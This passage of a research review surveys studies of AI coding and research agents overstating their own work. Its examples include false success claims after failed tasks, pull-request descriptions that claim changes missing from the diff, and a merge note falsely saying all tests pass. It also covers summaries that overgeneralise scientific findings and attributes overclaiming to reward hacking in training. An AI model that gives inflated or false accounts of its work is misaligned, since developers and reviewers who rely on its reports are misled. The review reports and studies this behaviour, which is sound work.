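| Smyth and colleagues | Gap in a review denied or left unmentioned | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Any claim that the records contradict or fail to support | 435 work reports | 37.2% |
| Advani | Success claimed after a failure | 1,730 failed tasks | 35.6% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreported work that a developer objected to | 16,118 disputes | 22.6% |
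| Wang and colleagues | Completion claimed against the records | 61 closing reports | 14.8% |
| Review of 8,600 sessions | Severe overselling | Coding sessions | 1.8% |

The 37.2% and 1.8% figures come largely from the same collection of sessions, so the gap between them is mostly due to different definitions. Yang and colleagues counted every unfaithful claim, including the to-do list with the wrong total. The reviewers of the 8,600 sessions counted a case as severe only if it had serious consequences, such as untested code reaching a live product, or if the agent's behaviour was flagrant. They excluded honest mistakes, had a second model argue against every severe verdict, and treated unclear cases as not severe. They also found misleading omissions hard to detect, because this means checking a whole session for something that isn't there. The 1.8% figure is a reasonable estimate of how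 often a session contains a provably serious false claim, but a poor guide to how often a report contains an error.

The figure from Tang and colleagues is a share of disputes, not of sessions. It corresponds to about 3,640 disputes, which would affect under 18% of the sessions even if each took place in a different one. Yang and colleagues found false claims in twice that proportion of their sessions, while reading only one report from each. The two collections differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that developers don't object to most false claims. Some probably notice and fix the problem themselves, and others don't notice.

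Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting makes up a growing share of disputes. Disputes became less frequent overall during the same period, so agents may just have improved faster at other things. The increase in share was not statistically significant when the researchers analyzed code-editor agents and command-line agents separately.

Advani found that the rate of false success claims varied widely by setting: agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check whether the phone was working, which may have discouraged or exposed false claims. The telecom tasks also differ in other ways, and Advani notes that isolating the cause would require more settings of this kind.

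In the AgentSWE experiments, all nine false reports claimed that the work was complete, and none of the reports that admitted partial failure conflicted with the records. An admission of failure seems much more reliable than a claim of success.

### Why agents overclaim

Researchers most often attribute agents' false reports to training that rewards the appearance of success. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader relies mainly on the closing message, an agent that reads 100 of 240 proofs and claims to have read them all can score as well as one that reads all 240. An agent that admits it read only 100 might score worse than both. Smyth and colleagues add that many graders give one score for a whole run, so a false sentence in an otherwise successful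 run gets reinforced with everything else.

This is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. Smyth and colleagues also describe another route to the same behaviour, goal misgeneralisation. Perhaps the training tasks were short enough that the model always did the work it reported. Doing the work and claiming to have done it would then have earned the same reward, so the model could have learned only to claim that the work was done. False claims would appear later, on long and tedious tasks. Developers need graders that check the trace if current graders are missing false claims, but if none arose in training, better graders would have no false claims to catch until developers added longer tasks.

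Several pieces of evidence support the idea that graders reward confident reports:

- OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, according to Smyth and colleagues.
- Advani had five language models judge whether agents had completed their tasks. Attempts that used confident wording scored 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, whatever had actually happened.
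- Yang and colleagues cite the case of Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts how software will respond to an agent. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the predictions more accurate.

None of this shows that the same pressure produced the false reports in SWE-chat or OverclaimBench, and Smyth and colleagues did not test whether it did. OpenAI's attempted remedy also suggests that the explanation is not simple. OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, but its later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps learning to admit that a task is impossible does not teach a model to admit that it skipped part of a possible one.

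Many false claims also have simpler explanations. The agent that changed the default limit probably did not know that the page was overriding it, and inferred the result from the edit without looking at the page. The model that silently corrected the flawed proof may have reproduced a familiar argument from memory instead of checking the one in the file. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 48% of the disputes about misreporting because the logs contained too little information. An agent that knows it skipped 140 proofs needs different training from one that wrongly believes its fix works. The second might benefit more from an instruction to check the page.

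### What developers publish about their own models

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the tests it ran and the problems it found. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now list false reports among those problems. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" as a misaligned behaviour in coding work. They also quote a warning from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

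Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an article about the card, Anthropic documented recurring failures by Mythos 5 in 886 of its own working sessions. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. In the card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to state things it knows to be false.

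OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the previous generation. The flags cover many kinds of behaviour, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement was in the accuracy of Astra's reports on its own work. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored zero on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. The news site Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt as responding that he does not find it encouraging when specific bad behaviours fall from a high rate to about zero in one generation.

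Fable 5 did well on one test of honest reporting and badly on another, which is a reason to be careful with such numbers. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and some features are missing. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the June card that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. On OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The failures in Anthropic's test appear in the session, so an honest summary only has to repeat them. In OverclaimBench, an unread file leaves no error message, so the agent has to compare what it read with what the user asked for and then report what it missed.

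## Commit messages, pull-request descriptions and changelogs written by AI

Besides closing messages to the developer, agents write texts that stay with the code, and most readers of those texts never saw the developer's request. A reviewer reads the pull-request description while deciding whether to merge a change into the project's main code. A maintainer tracing a bug years later reads the commit messages. People who use the software usually see only the changelog or its more polished version, the release notes.

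### Who relies on these texts

Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) surveyed developers in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*. Of the 57 who gave usable answers, 60% rated pull-request descriptions very or extremely important. Their reasons included understanding a change before judging it and having a record for later reference and audits.

Many agent-written pull requests get little reading before they are merged. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. Only 7,408 drew a comment from a human reviewer. The median request from OpenAI's agent Codex closed about 72 seconds after it opened, and 83% of Codex's requests were merged. Some developers had probably inspected the work in Codex beforehand, but few people could compare a description with a diff in 72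 seconds. Acceptance also doesn't seem to depend on good writing. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Codex's commit messages had the lowest quality ratings of the five agents, although projects accepted a large share of its requests.

A commit message may therefore get its first careful reading long after the merge, when something has gone wrong. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from 2018, before coding agents. Someone added a hidden program to event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library, to steal the keys to Bitcoin wallets. The commit message described a routine update, and the program went unnoticed for several months.

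Agents also read the commit history to work out why the code is the way it is. According to *Lore* (2026), a proposal for recording more in commit messages, the messages agents write are typically "a lossy compression of information already present" in the diff. Such messages are of little use to later readers, who can see what changed from the diff but often can't find the reason anywhere except the commit message.

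### Descriptions that do not match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured how often an agent's description disagrees with its diff. They took 23,247 closed requests from AIDev, the public collection that Watanabe and colleagues also used, and gave each a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

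The scope part of the score is high if the description's length suits the amount of code changed, the file-type part if the kinds of files it mentions, such as tests, really changed, and the task-type part if its wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and the team chose the cutoff that agreed best with those labels, 0.61. A description that claims new tests when the diff contains none, but is otherwise perfect, scores 0.60 and just fails. A description that is completely wrong about scope but otherwise perfect scores 0.70 and passes.

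By this measure, 406 requests, or 1.7%, had a serious mismatch. The true share is probably higher, because the score missed 45% of the mismatched requests in the hand-labelled sample, although about a quarter of those it flagged were fine. The score also doesn't check whether the code does what the description says. If an agent writes "fixes the login bug" and edits the login code without fixing the bug, the request passes. That largely explains why the figure is so far below Yang and colleagues' 37% for closing reports.

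To find out what the mismatches were like, the researchers classified 432 requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly wrong. They used eight categories, and three of them cover 86% of the cases:

- **Phantom changes (45.4%).** The description claims a change that the diff does not contain. These are unsupported claims.
- **Understated scope (22.0%).** The description leaves out a significant part of the change, which is an omission.
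- **Placeholder or incomplete text (18.8%).** The description is generic or boilerplate.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The breakdown by agent suggests a more ordinary explanation for this gap than reviewers penalizing bad descriptions.

| Agent | Flagged requests | Accepted, flagged | Accepted, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
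| Cursor | 31 of 682 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 11 of 2,891 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

Copilot produced more than half of the flagged requests, and projects accepted eight of those. Without Copilot, projects accepted 62% of flagged requests and 83% of the rest, which shrinks the gap from 52 percentage points to about 20. Phantom changes made up 74% of Copilot's mismatches. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]", for work in progress. Many of Copilot's phantom changes may therefore have been plans for work that the agent never finished, and a maintainer would reject an empty change even if its description was honest. Mismatch was still associated with lower acceptance after the researchers adjusted for the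 agent, the kind of task and the size of the change.

Flagged requests that were merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 for unflagged ones. A few very slow requests inflate the flagged average. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 merged requests in the flagged group, and its averages work out to about 34 hours, so the remaining three must have averaged around five weeks. The same breakdown gives about 13 hours for the unflagged requests. The gap is still large, but it is waiting time, so Gong and colleagues overstate the difference when they call it about 40 wasted hours per request. Reviewers left fewer comments on the flagged requests.

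### Single commits and whole requests

Two other teams used AIDev to compare agents with people, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Both used embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how similar two lists are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common.

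Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared how well agents and people describe code changes. For single commits, they had a model write a message from each diff and measured its similarity to the real message. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also graded the real messages, with a median of 4 out of 10 for agents and 2 for people. For whole pull requests, Pham and Ghaleb compared the description with the commit messages, and people scored slightly higher, 0.88 to 0.86. They conclude that agents describe individual commits precisely but struggle to combine them into one account.

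The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. The median agent request contains a single commit, so at least half of the agents' requests gave them nothing to combine. The comparison for whole requests also leaves out the code, so a description that repeats an agent's false commit message agrees with it perfectly. A person could score lower for explaining in the description why the change was necessary, because the commit messages may not mention it.

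In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared descriptions with diffs for 24,014 pull requests by AI agents and 5,081 by people. Descriptions and diffs shared few words, but their median similarity, measured with an embedding model, was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. They judge that agents' descriptions are generally consistent with the code, and match it at least as well as people's do.

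Both findings can be true, partly because the teams compared different pairs of texts. An agent's description can match its diff well and still resemble its commit messages slightly less than a person's description resembles theirs. Ogenrwot and Businge also studied only merged requests, whereas 291 of the 406 that Gong and colleagues flagged were not merged. The high scores are hard to interpret. The lowest score for any agent request was 0.72, and the team did not score descriptions against the wrong diffs, so it is unclear how close a match 0.94 indicates.

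### One false word

A similarity score measures whether two texts are about the same things, and a false description is usually about the same things as a true one. In this invented diff, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

```
 def save_upload(file):
-    if file.size > 10 * MB:
+    if file.size > 50 * MB:
         raise TooLarge(file)
-    check_malware(file)
     store(file)
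```

The change lets people upload bigger files and stops checking them for malware. Here are three descriptions an agent might write:

1. "Raises the upload limit from 10 MB to 50 MB and removes the virus scan."
2. "Raises the upload limit from 10 MB to 50 MB and keeps the virus scan."
3. "Raises the upload limit from 10 MB to 50 MB."

The simplest similarity score compares word counts. It multiplies the two counts of each word that appears in both texts, adds up the results, and divides the total by the lengths of both texts' lists of counts. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. The changed lines contain "file" three times, "if", "size" and "MB" twice each, and "10", "50", "check" and "malware" once each, so their length is √25 = 5. Only "10", "50" and "MB" also appear in the descriptions, and they add 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 to the total for each description.

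| Description | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the scan (true) | 6 ÷ (5 × √19) | 0.28 |
| Keeps the scan (false) | 6 ÷ (5 × √19) | 0.28 |
| Does not mention the scan | 6 ÷ (5 × √12) | 0.35 |

The true and false descriptions get the same score because neither "removes" nor "keeps" appears in the diff. The description that hides the security problem scores highest because it uses fewer words for things that have a different name in the diff.

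Embeddings handle synonyms, so they would probably connect "virus scan" with "check_malware". But when Gong and colleagues tried a small embedding model as an alternative to their own score, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were correct.

A more direct test is to change the code and see whether the summary changes with it. Khatib, Vasilescu and Pu (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, had GPT-4 summarise a program, altered part of its logic, and checked whether a new summary reflected the change. Accuracy was 76.5% for single functions and 17.3% for programs that run several threads at once. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the figures are out of date, but the method would catch the second description above and could catch the third.

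Language models that check commit messages against diffs also reject many accurate messages. Zhang and colleagues altered accurate commit messages in seven ways, such as swapping "add" for "remove", naming the wrong file, or leaving out part of the change. Six openly available models caught 86% of the altered messages on average, but also rejected 36% of the accurate ones. They did worst on messages that misstated the purpose of a change. If 17 in every 1,000 descriptions were wrong, as Gong and colleagues' figure suggests, a checker with those rates would catch about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 356 accurate ones.

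A polished description may also sway a model judging the work. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) had a model judge whether pull requests contained evidence of proper testing, and agents' requests did better than matched human ones. Adjusting for size, linked issues and included tests removed 34% to 60% of the lead. The remaining difference was indistinguishable from zero on the one measure that a fixed rule decided from the files, without using the description. The model's verdicts also agreed poorly with human labels, so the study is better evidence of how the model judges than of how well agents test their work.

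### Invented details

Reading the messages one by one is slow, but it finds errors that automatic scores miss. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) did this in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* for 268 code changes, each with commit messages from three models. Depending on the model, 14% to 22% of the messages contained something the change contradicted or didn't support. One message described a fix for version 3 of a protocol when the code added support for versions below 3. The best single automatic measure ranked a faulty message as more suspect than a sound one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining several measures raised this to 75%. The three models were small and trained by the researchers for the task, and today's agents very likely do better.

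Current agents can still make false statements in merge notes, where they do the most damage. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a simulated office in which gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had to prepare a change for release. The log showed a test run with 12 passes and one failure, then a colleague's commit labelled "isolated diagnostics", then a run with 12 passes and no failures. A file in that commit had disabled the failing test, which had failed because of a real bug. The agent never opened the file, and it drafted a merge note for the release managers that began "All tests pass. No test disabled." The log showed that the number of tests had dropped from 13 to 12, but someone reading only the note would have had no reason to check.

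### Changelogs and release notes

Evidence on AI-written changelogs is much thinner, and most of it concerns whether the notes read well and resemble human-written ones. *ReleaseEval* (Meng, Ren and Visser, 2025) collected 94,987 release notes from 3,369 projects. Three experienced programmers rated 1,000 of them, and completeness scored lowest, at 3.85 out of 5, so the standard to beat is not very high. The researchers then trained a small model to write notes from three kinds of input, and the programmers rated 100 of its outputs.

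| What the model worked from | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Commit messages | 3.83 | 3.59 |
| Commit messages and how the commits branch and merge | 4.02 | 3.68 |
| Diffs | 3.65 | 2.79 |

The notes written from diffs were the worst. In one example, they missed several important updates. The notes written from commit messages caught more of these updates, but they included unrelated changes and listed several items with different usernames than the published notes did.

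The difference in input length helps explain the result. On average, a release in the collection has about 14 commits, whose messages total roughly 200 tokens, the same length as the finished notes. The diffs total nearly 19,000 tokens. A model given the messages hardly has to summarise, while one given the diffs has to decide what matters. Current models can take in far more text than the small one in this study, so they may cope better with diffs.

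Commit messages will remain the easier source to summarize, though, and a model that sees only the messages can't tell when one is wrong. If 2% of commit messages were false and the errors fell at random, about a quarter of releases with 14 commits would include at least one false message (1 − 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.25). Nobody seems to have measured whether such errors reach users. *LLM-Augmented Release Intelligence* (2026) presents a system that emails AI-written summaries of software changes to a company's engineers. Its developers acknowledge that they have not tested the summaries for accuracy or completeness, because the checked examples they would need do not exist.

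## AI summaries of scientific papers and the caveats they lose

Research agents read earlier papers before they run experiments, and the people who rely on those agents may know the papers only from the agents' summaries. Anyone can compare these summaries with the published text, so researchers know more about errors in them than about errors in changelogs. Many of the errors are omissions, where the summary reports a real result but leaves out the conditions the authors attached to it, such as who took part, how long the trial lasted or how sure the authors were.

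### Results that become general rules

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their sources, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, all from leading journals. They counted three forms of overgeneralisation, which is a conclusion broader than the one in the source.

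| Change | Source | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| A result about particular patients becomes a general rule | "aspirin compared with enoxaparin resulted in a significantly higher rate of symptomatic VTE" | "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin in preventing symptomatic VTE" |
| The past tense becomes the present | Coffee "did not result in significantly more daily premature atrial contractions" | Coffee "does not significantly increase the occurrence of premature atrial contractions" |
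| A finding becomes advice | Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention" | "Mediterranean diet should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" |

VTE is a blood clot in a vein, and the original sentence covers only the 90 days after a hip or knee replacement. The coffee example would mislead few readers, and the diet paper had itself come close to giving the advice. A worse case is dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. In the trial, weekly injections at either of two doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The paper's concluding sentence gives the doses and the 26 weeks, and doesn't mention safety.

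The percentages Peters and Chin-Yee report are differences between two counts. Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already contained at least one of these broad kinds of conclusion, and 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries did, so its rate is 45%. The paper's headline range, 26% to 73%, covers three models and three versions of the prompt.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request for accuracy |
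|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, and Claude was the only model whose summaries did not get worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may have backfired in the way that telling someone not to think of a pink elephant does, but they did not test the idea.

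They also compared three of the models with NEJM Journal Watch, a service in which medical experts summarise new studies for doctors. The experts' summaries were not statistically significantly broader than the articles, but the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. An odds ratio can make a difference in frequency sound larger than it is. If 30 of 100 expert summaries contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 68 of 100 AI summaries would, a little over twice as many. Experts writing for other experts are also a demanding standard, and a university press office might do no better than the models.

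Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether other evidence justified the broader conclusions, and their measure depends heavily on verb tense. In their breakdown for the four oldest models, the number of summaries that changed past tense to present equals the total number of overgeneralised summaries for every model and every request. Their overgeneralisation rates therefore combine harmless changes, like the one in the coffee sentence, with dangerous ones, like the one in the dulaglutide sentence.

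### Newer models

The newest of these models date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the procedure on 2026 models. The closest work is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measured how certain a text sounds instead of how broad it is. For example, a summary that turns "may cause" into "causes" makes the finding sound more certain without applying it to more people. The researchers had five models summarise 500 abstracts, then matched each finding in a summary to the same finding in the abstract. GPT-5.4 mini compared the two versions without knowing which was the original and picked the more certain one.

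Depending on the model, 15% to 25% of the findings changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In a separate test on single sentences, GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the average human rating better than a typical rater did. But the raters often disagreed, and the team did not have people check the results for whole abstracts.

Llama 3.3 70B did worst of the ten models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but only 12% of its findings became more certain in the newer test, among the lowest rates. Part of the difference is that Peters and Chin-Yee counted summaries, while the newer test counted findings. If each summary contains five findings and each finding has a 12.3% chance of coming out too certain, about half of all summaries contain at least one that is too certain (1 − 0.877⁵ ≈ 0.48).

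Larger models did not reliably preserve a finding's certainty. When Belem and colleagues asked models to report a single finding in the style of a newspaper, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the finding's certainty in 56% of cases, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46% of cases but made the finding more certain in only 15%, so it understated findings about twice as often as it overstated them. The journalists who had covered the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, though they were not following the same instructions.

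Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested more recent systems on a harder task, writing a report from many sources. They use "smoothing" for a conclusion that has some support but is stronger than the sources as a whole allow. For each conclusion in a report, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for limits and contradictions. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, with 3 or more meaning materially misleading.

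Across four sets of questions, about a quarter of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with about half from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% from Gemini Deep Research. In one Gemini-style overstatement, easy to recognise from its verb, a report claimed that a way of training on data held by separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of those institutions having different kinds of data, when the evidence shows that it only reduces the problem. Another report claimed that three techniques for speeding up models would together keep very large models fast, although its sources had tested each technique separately.

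The percentages are rough because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more. But the differences between systems are large, which suggests the choice of product matters more than its release date.

### Caveats that were never in the abstract

Many AI systems read little more than a paper's abstract, so they cannot repeat caveats that appear only in the full text. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, gave about 34,000 full articles from eight journals to gpt-oss-120b. The model rated the strength of each article's main claim in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions on a scale from 1 to 10. The comparison covers the roughly 14,000 articles that received all three ratings. In six of the eight journals, which cover fields such as chemistry, healthcare and electronics, the claim was weakest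 in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, the ratings differed little between sections.

Thelwall used one model as the only rater and took all the journals from one publisher. He argues that human ratings are unnecessary because the question is how a model would read the text. That is reasonable for that question, but the result doesn't establish that human readers would also find the abstracts overconfident.

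Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that the rate of hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" in machine-learning abstracts fell 22.8% after language models came into wide use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The drop is consistent with authors using AI to write but doesn't prove that AI caused it. The practical effect is small, because at the earlier rate a 200-word abstract contained 0.38 such words on average, so most contained none.

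Research agents often read even less than an abstract. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna worked almost entirely from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, about 100 words. It opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The researchers then reran the questions, giving the agents the full text of the documents they had cited, instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both.

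| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

*Share of conclusions scoring 3 or more for smoothing*

Full documents alone helped only a little, so missing text explains only part of the overstatement. Instructions alone could not supply a caveat that the agent had never seen. Full documents and instructions together removed more than half of the misleading conclusions. The reports also became longer, so the reduction did not come from writing less.

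These instructions worked, perhaps because they were more specific than the request for accuracy that had backfired in the older study. Belem and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they told models to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate. This reduced changes in certainty, but increases still outnumbered decreases. Only an explicit instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases roughly equal, and even then about 40% of the rewritten sentences differed in certainty from the originals.

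### Choosing what matters

A model with the whole document still has to select what to include in the summary. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had scientists judge AI answers to questions about papers the scientists had written. One scientist asked how a team had tested an array of microphones before deploying it. The answer included the place and year of a test, the replacement of 8 of the 185 microphones, and the sensors' exposure to extreme temperatures and humidity. The scientist called it accurate but incomplete because it left out the main test, the source of most of what the team learned about improving the array.

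An omission like this is very hard to notice without knowing the work. The model developer who reviewed the same answer saw that it lacked detail, but only the scientist recognised that it gave the tests in the wrong order.

Newer models make related mistakes when they report on their own experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives models tasks from its staff's regular work and grades them as it would an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on several other models. Astra set too low a limit on how much text each model could generate, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

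An accurate log would confirm that 22% of the runs failed, so checking the number against the log would not reveal the error. The error is treating a fault in the set-up as a result, which gives a minor technical problem the most prominent place in the report. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a follow-up with newer models, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees and that they struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks.

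A fact's position in a long document may also affect whether a summary includes it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) cites earlier work on a "middle curse", in which many models ignore material from the middle of the source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that the average similarity between summaries and their sources was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning of the source, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. These differences are small, and the models tested were small and are now old.

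When a summary covers several documents, their order can matter as well. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites a case in which summaries of social media posts sorted by dialect could favour whichever group came first. Evidence on 2026 models is scarce. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) tests Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on videos, and some of that model's low scores reflect its shorter and more abstract summaries. It is still unclear how often current models drop the middle of a scientific paper.

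If they do, the usual order of a scientific paper makes its caveats easier to lose. The abstract comes first and the conclusions come last, and in most of the journals Thelwall studied, those sections contained the stronger claims. Authors were most cautious in the discussion, which comes between them.

### What a model can judge and what it reports

A model may read the right papers and reach the right conclusion, but still write a different one. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested this with the question of whether anyone has already studied an idea, which researchers ask before starting a project.

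Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers that reviewers for the Conference on Language Modeling had recently accepted as new. The papers appeared after the models were trained. Each model could search for earlier papers but could not find the one that answered the question. It first replied as it would to any researcher. Then, in a fresh session with the same papers it had found, it had to answer yes or no whether someone had already studied the question, and estimate the probability. Two other models sorted the ordinary replies by whether they presented the question as studied, plainly presented it as open, or hedged.

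The reporting gap is the share of questions a model judged unstudied minus the share it plainly described as open in its ordinary replies. For GPT-6 Astra, this is 98 − 8 = 90 percentage points.

| Model | Judged unstudied | Plainly reported as open | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
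| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

GPT-6 Sol was asked whether earlier research had tested if a model can predict, from a handful of someone's past decisions, which personal information they will share. Its ordinary reply began "Yes—substantially" and cited a paper on simulating people's privacy decisions. That paper had tested different privacy settings and used much more of each person's history. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Sol answered no and put the chance of earlier study at 30%.

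The models did not have this problem with questions that someone had studied. When they had the paper with the answer, they reported it plainly in 88% to 100% of their ordinary replies.

Some of the gap between the models' yes-or-no answers and their ordinary replies may be legitimate. A yes-or-no answer can't express "open, but others have come close", so a model could honestly answer no and still hedge when it has space to explain. But in 127 of the 210 cases where a model put the chance of earlier study at 10% or less, its ordinary reply still suggested that others had answered some or all of the question. The models also exaggerated how close the papers they cited came to answering the question. In the test on newly accepted papers, they claimed 43 times that a paper answered the question or came within one major difference of doing so. An independent check by GPT-6 Astra found 34 of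 those claims wrong, and the models rejected 31 of the 34 when they checked the papers separately.

Overgeneralising an earlier paper also makes a new idea look less original, so a researcher might drop a project that nobody has done. Zyskind found that a closely related paper was enough to trigger the effect. On a separate set of open questions, replacing the closest paper with one that shared only the topic cut hedging from 61% to 33%, while the models' yes-or-no judgements hardly changed.

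The problem was worse in more capable models. Zyskind gave 22 models the same questions and papers and ranked their general ability by a public index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. More capable models judged the questions more accurately (rank correlation 0.65), but they also had larger reporting gaps (0.81). Part of the second result follows from how the gap is defined, since a weak model that mistakes open questions for studied ones has little or no gap. But on the newly accepted papers, the share of plain replies also fell as ability rose (−0.75), so stronger models did report open questions less clearly. Among the 16 current models, the correlation between ability and the gap was weaker (0.59) and quite uncertain.

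Zyskind's method uses a fixed template for the final wording instead of leaving it to the model. The model gives its yes-or-no judgement and checks each cited paper separately. The template then puts the judgement first, followed by what the closest paper leaves unanswered and then the other papers as related work. With this method, the share of Astra's replies that plainly described the question as open rose from 8% to 95%. Simply asking the six models to begin with their judgement raised the share only from 52% to 63% when all of them had the same papers, and the rest of the reply still made the question sound partly answered.

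The 95% figure partly reflects the test's design, because the template presents the model's judgment just as plainly when it is wrong. When all six models had the same papers, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 wrongly judged that 15% and 18% of the open questions, respectively, had already been studied, and their repaired replies kept those errors. The test is also small, covers mostly machine learning and uses AI models as graders.

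The results of the paper checks depend on how much of each paper the model reads. In a further test on questions that someone had already studied, Astra's corrected replies still included the paper with the answer 73% of the time when the check covered only abstracts, and every time when it covered full texts.

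## Automatic scores for the accuracy of summaries

Checking thousands of summaries against their sources by hand is impractical, so the studies above used language models for much of the checking. Companies also use such software to screen text before a person reads it. Researchers measure how reliable a checker is by comparing its results with human judgments.

### Four kinds of score

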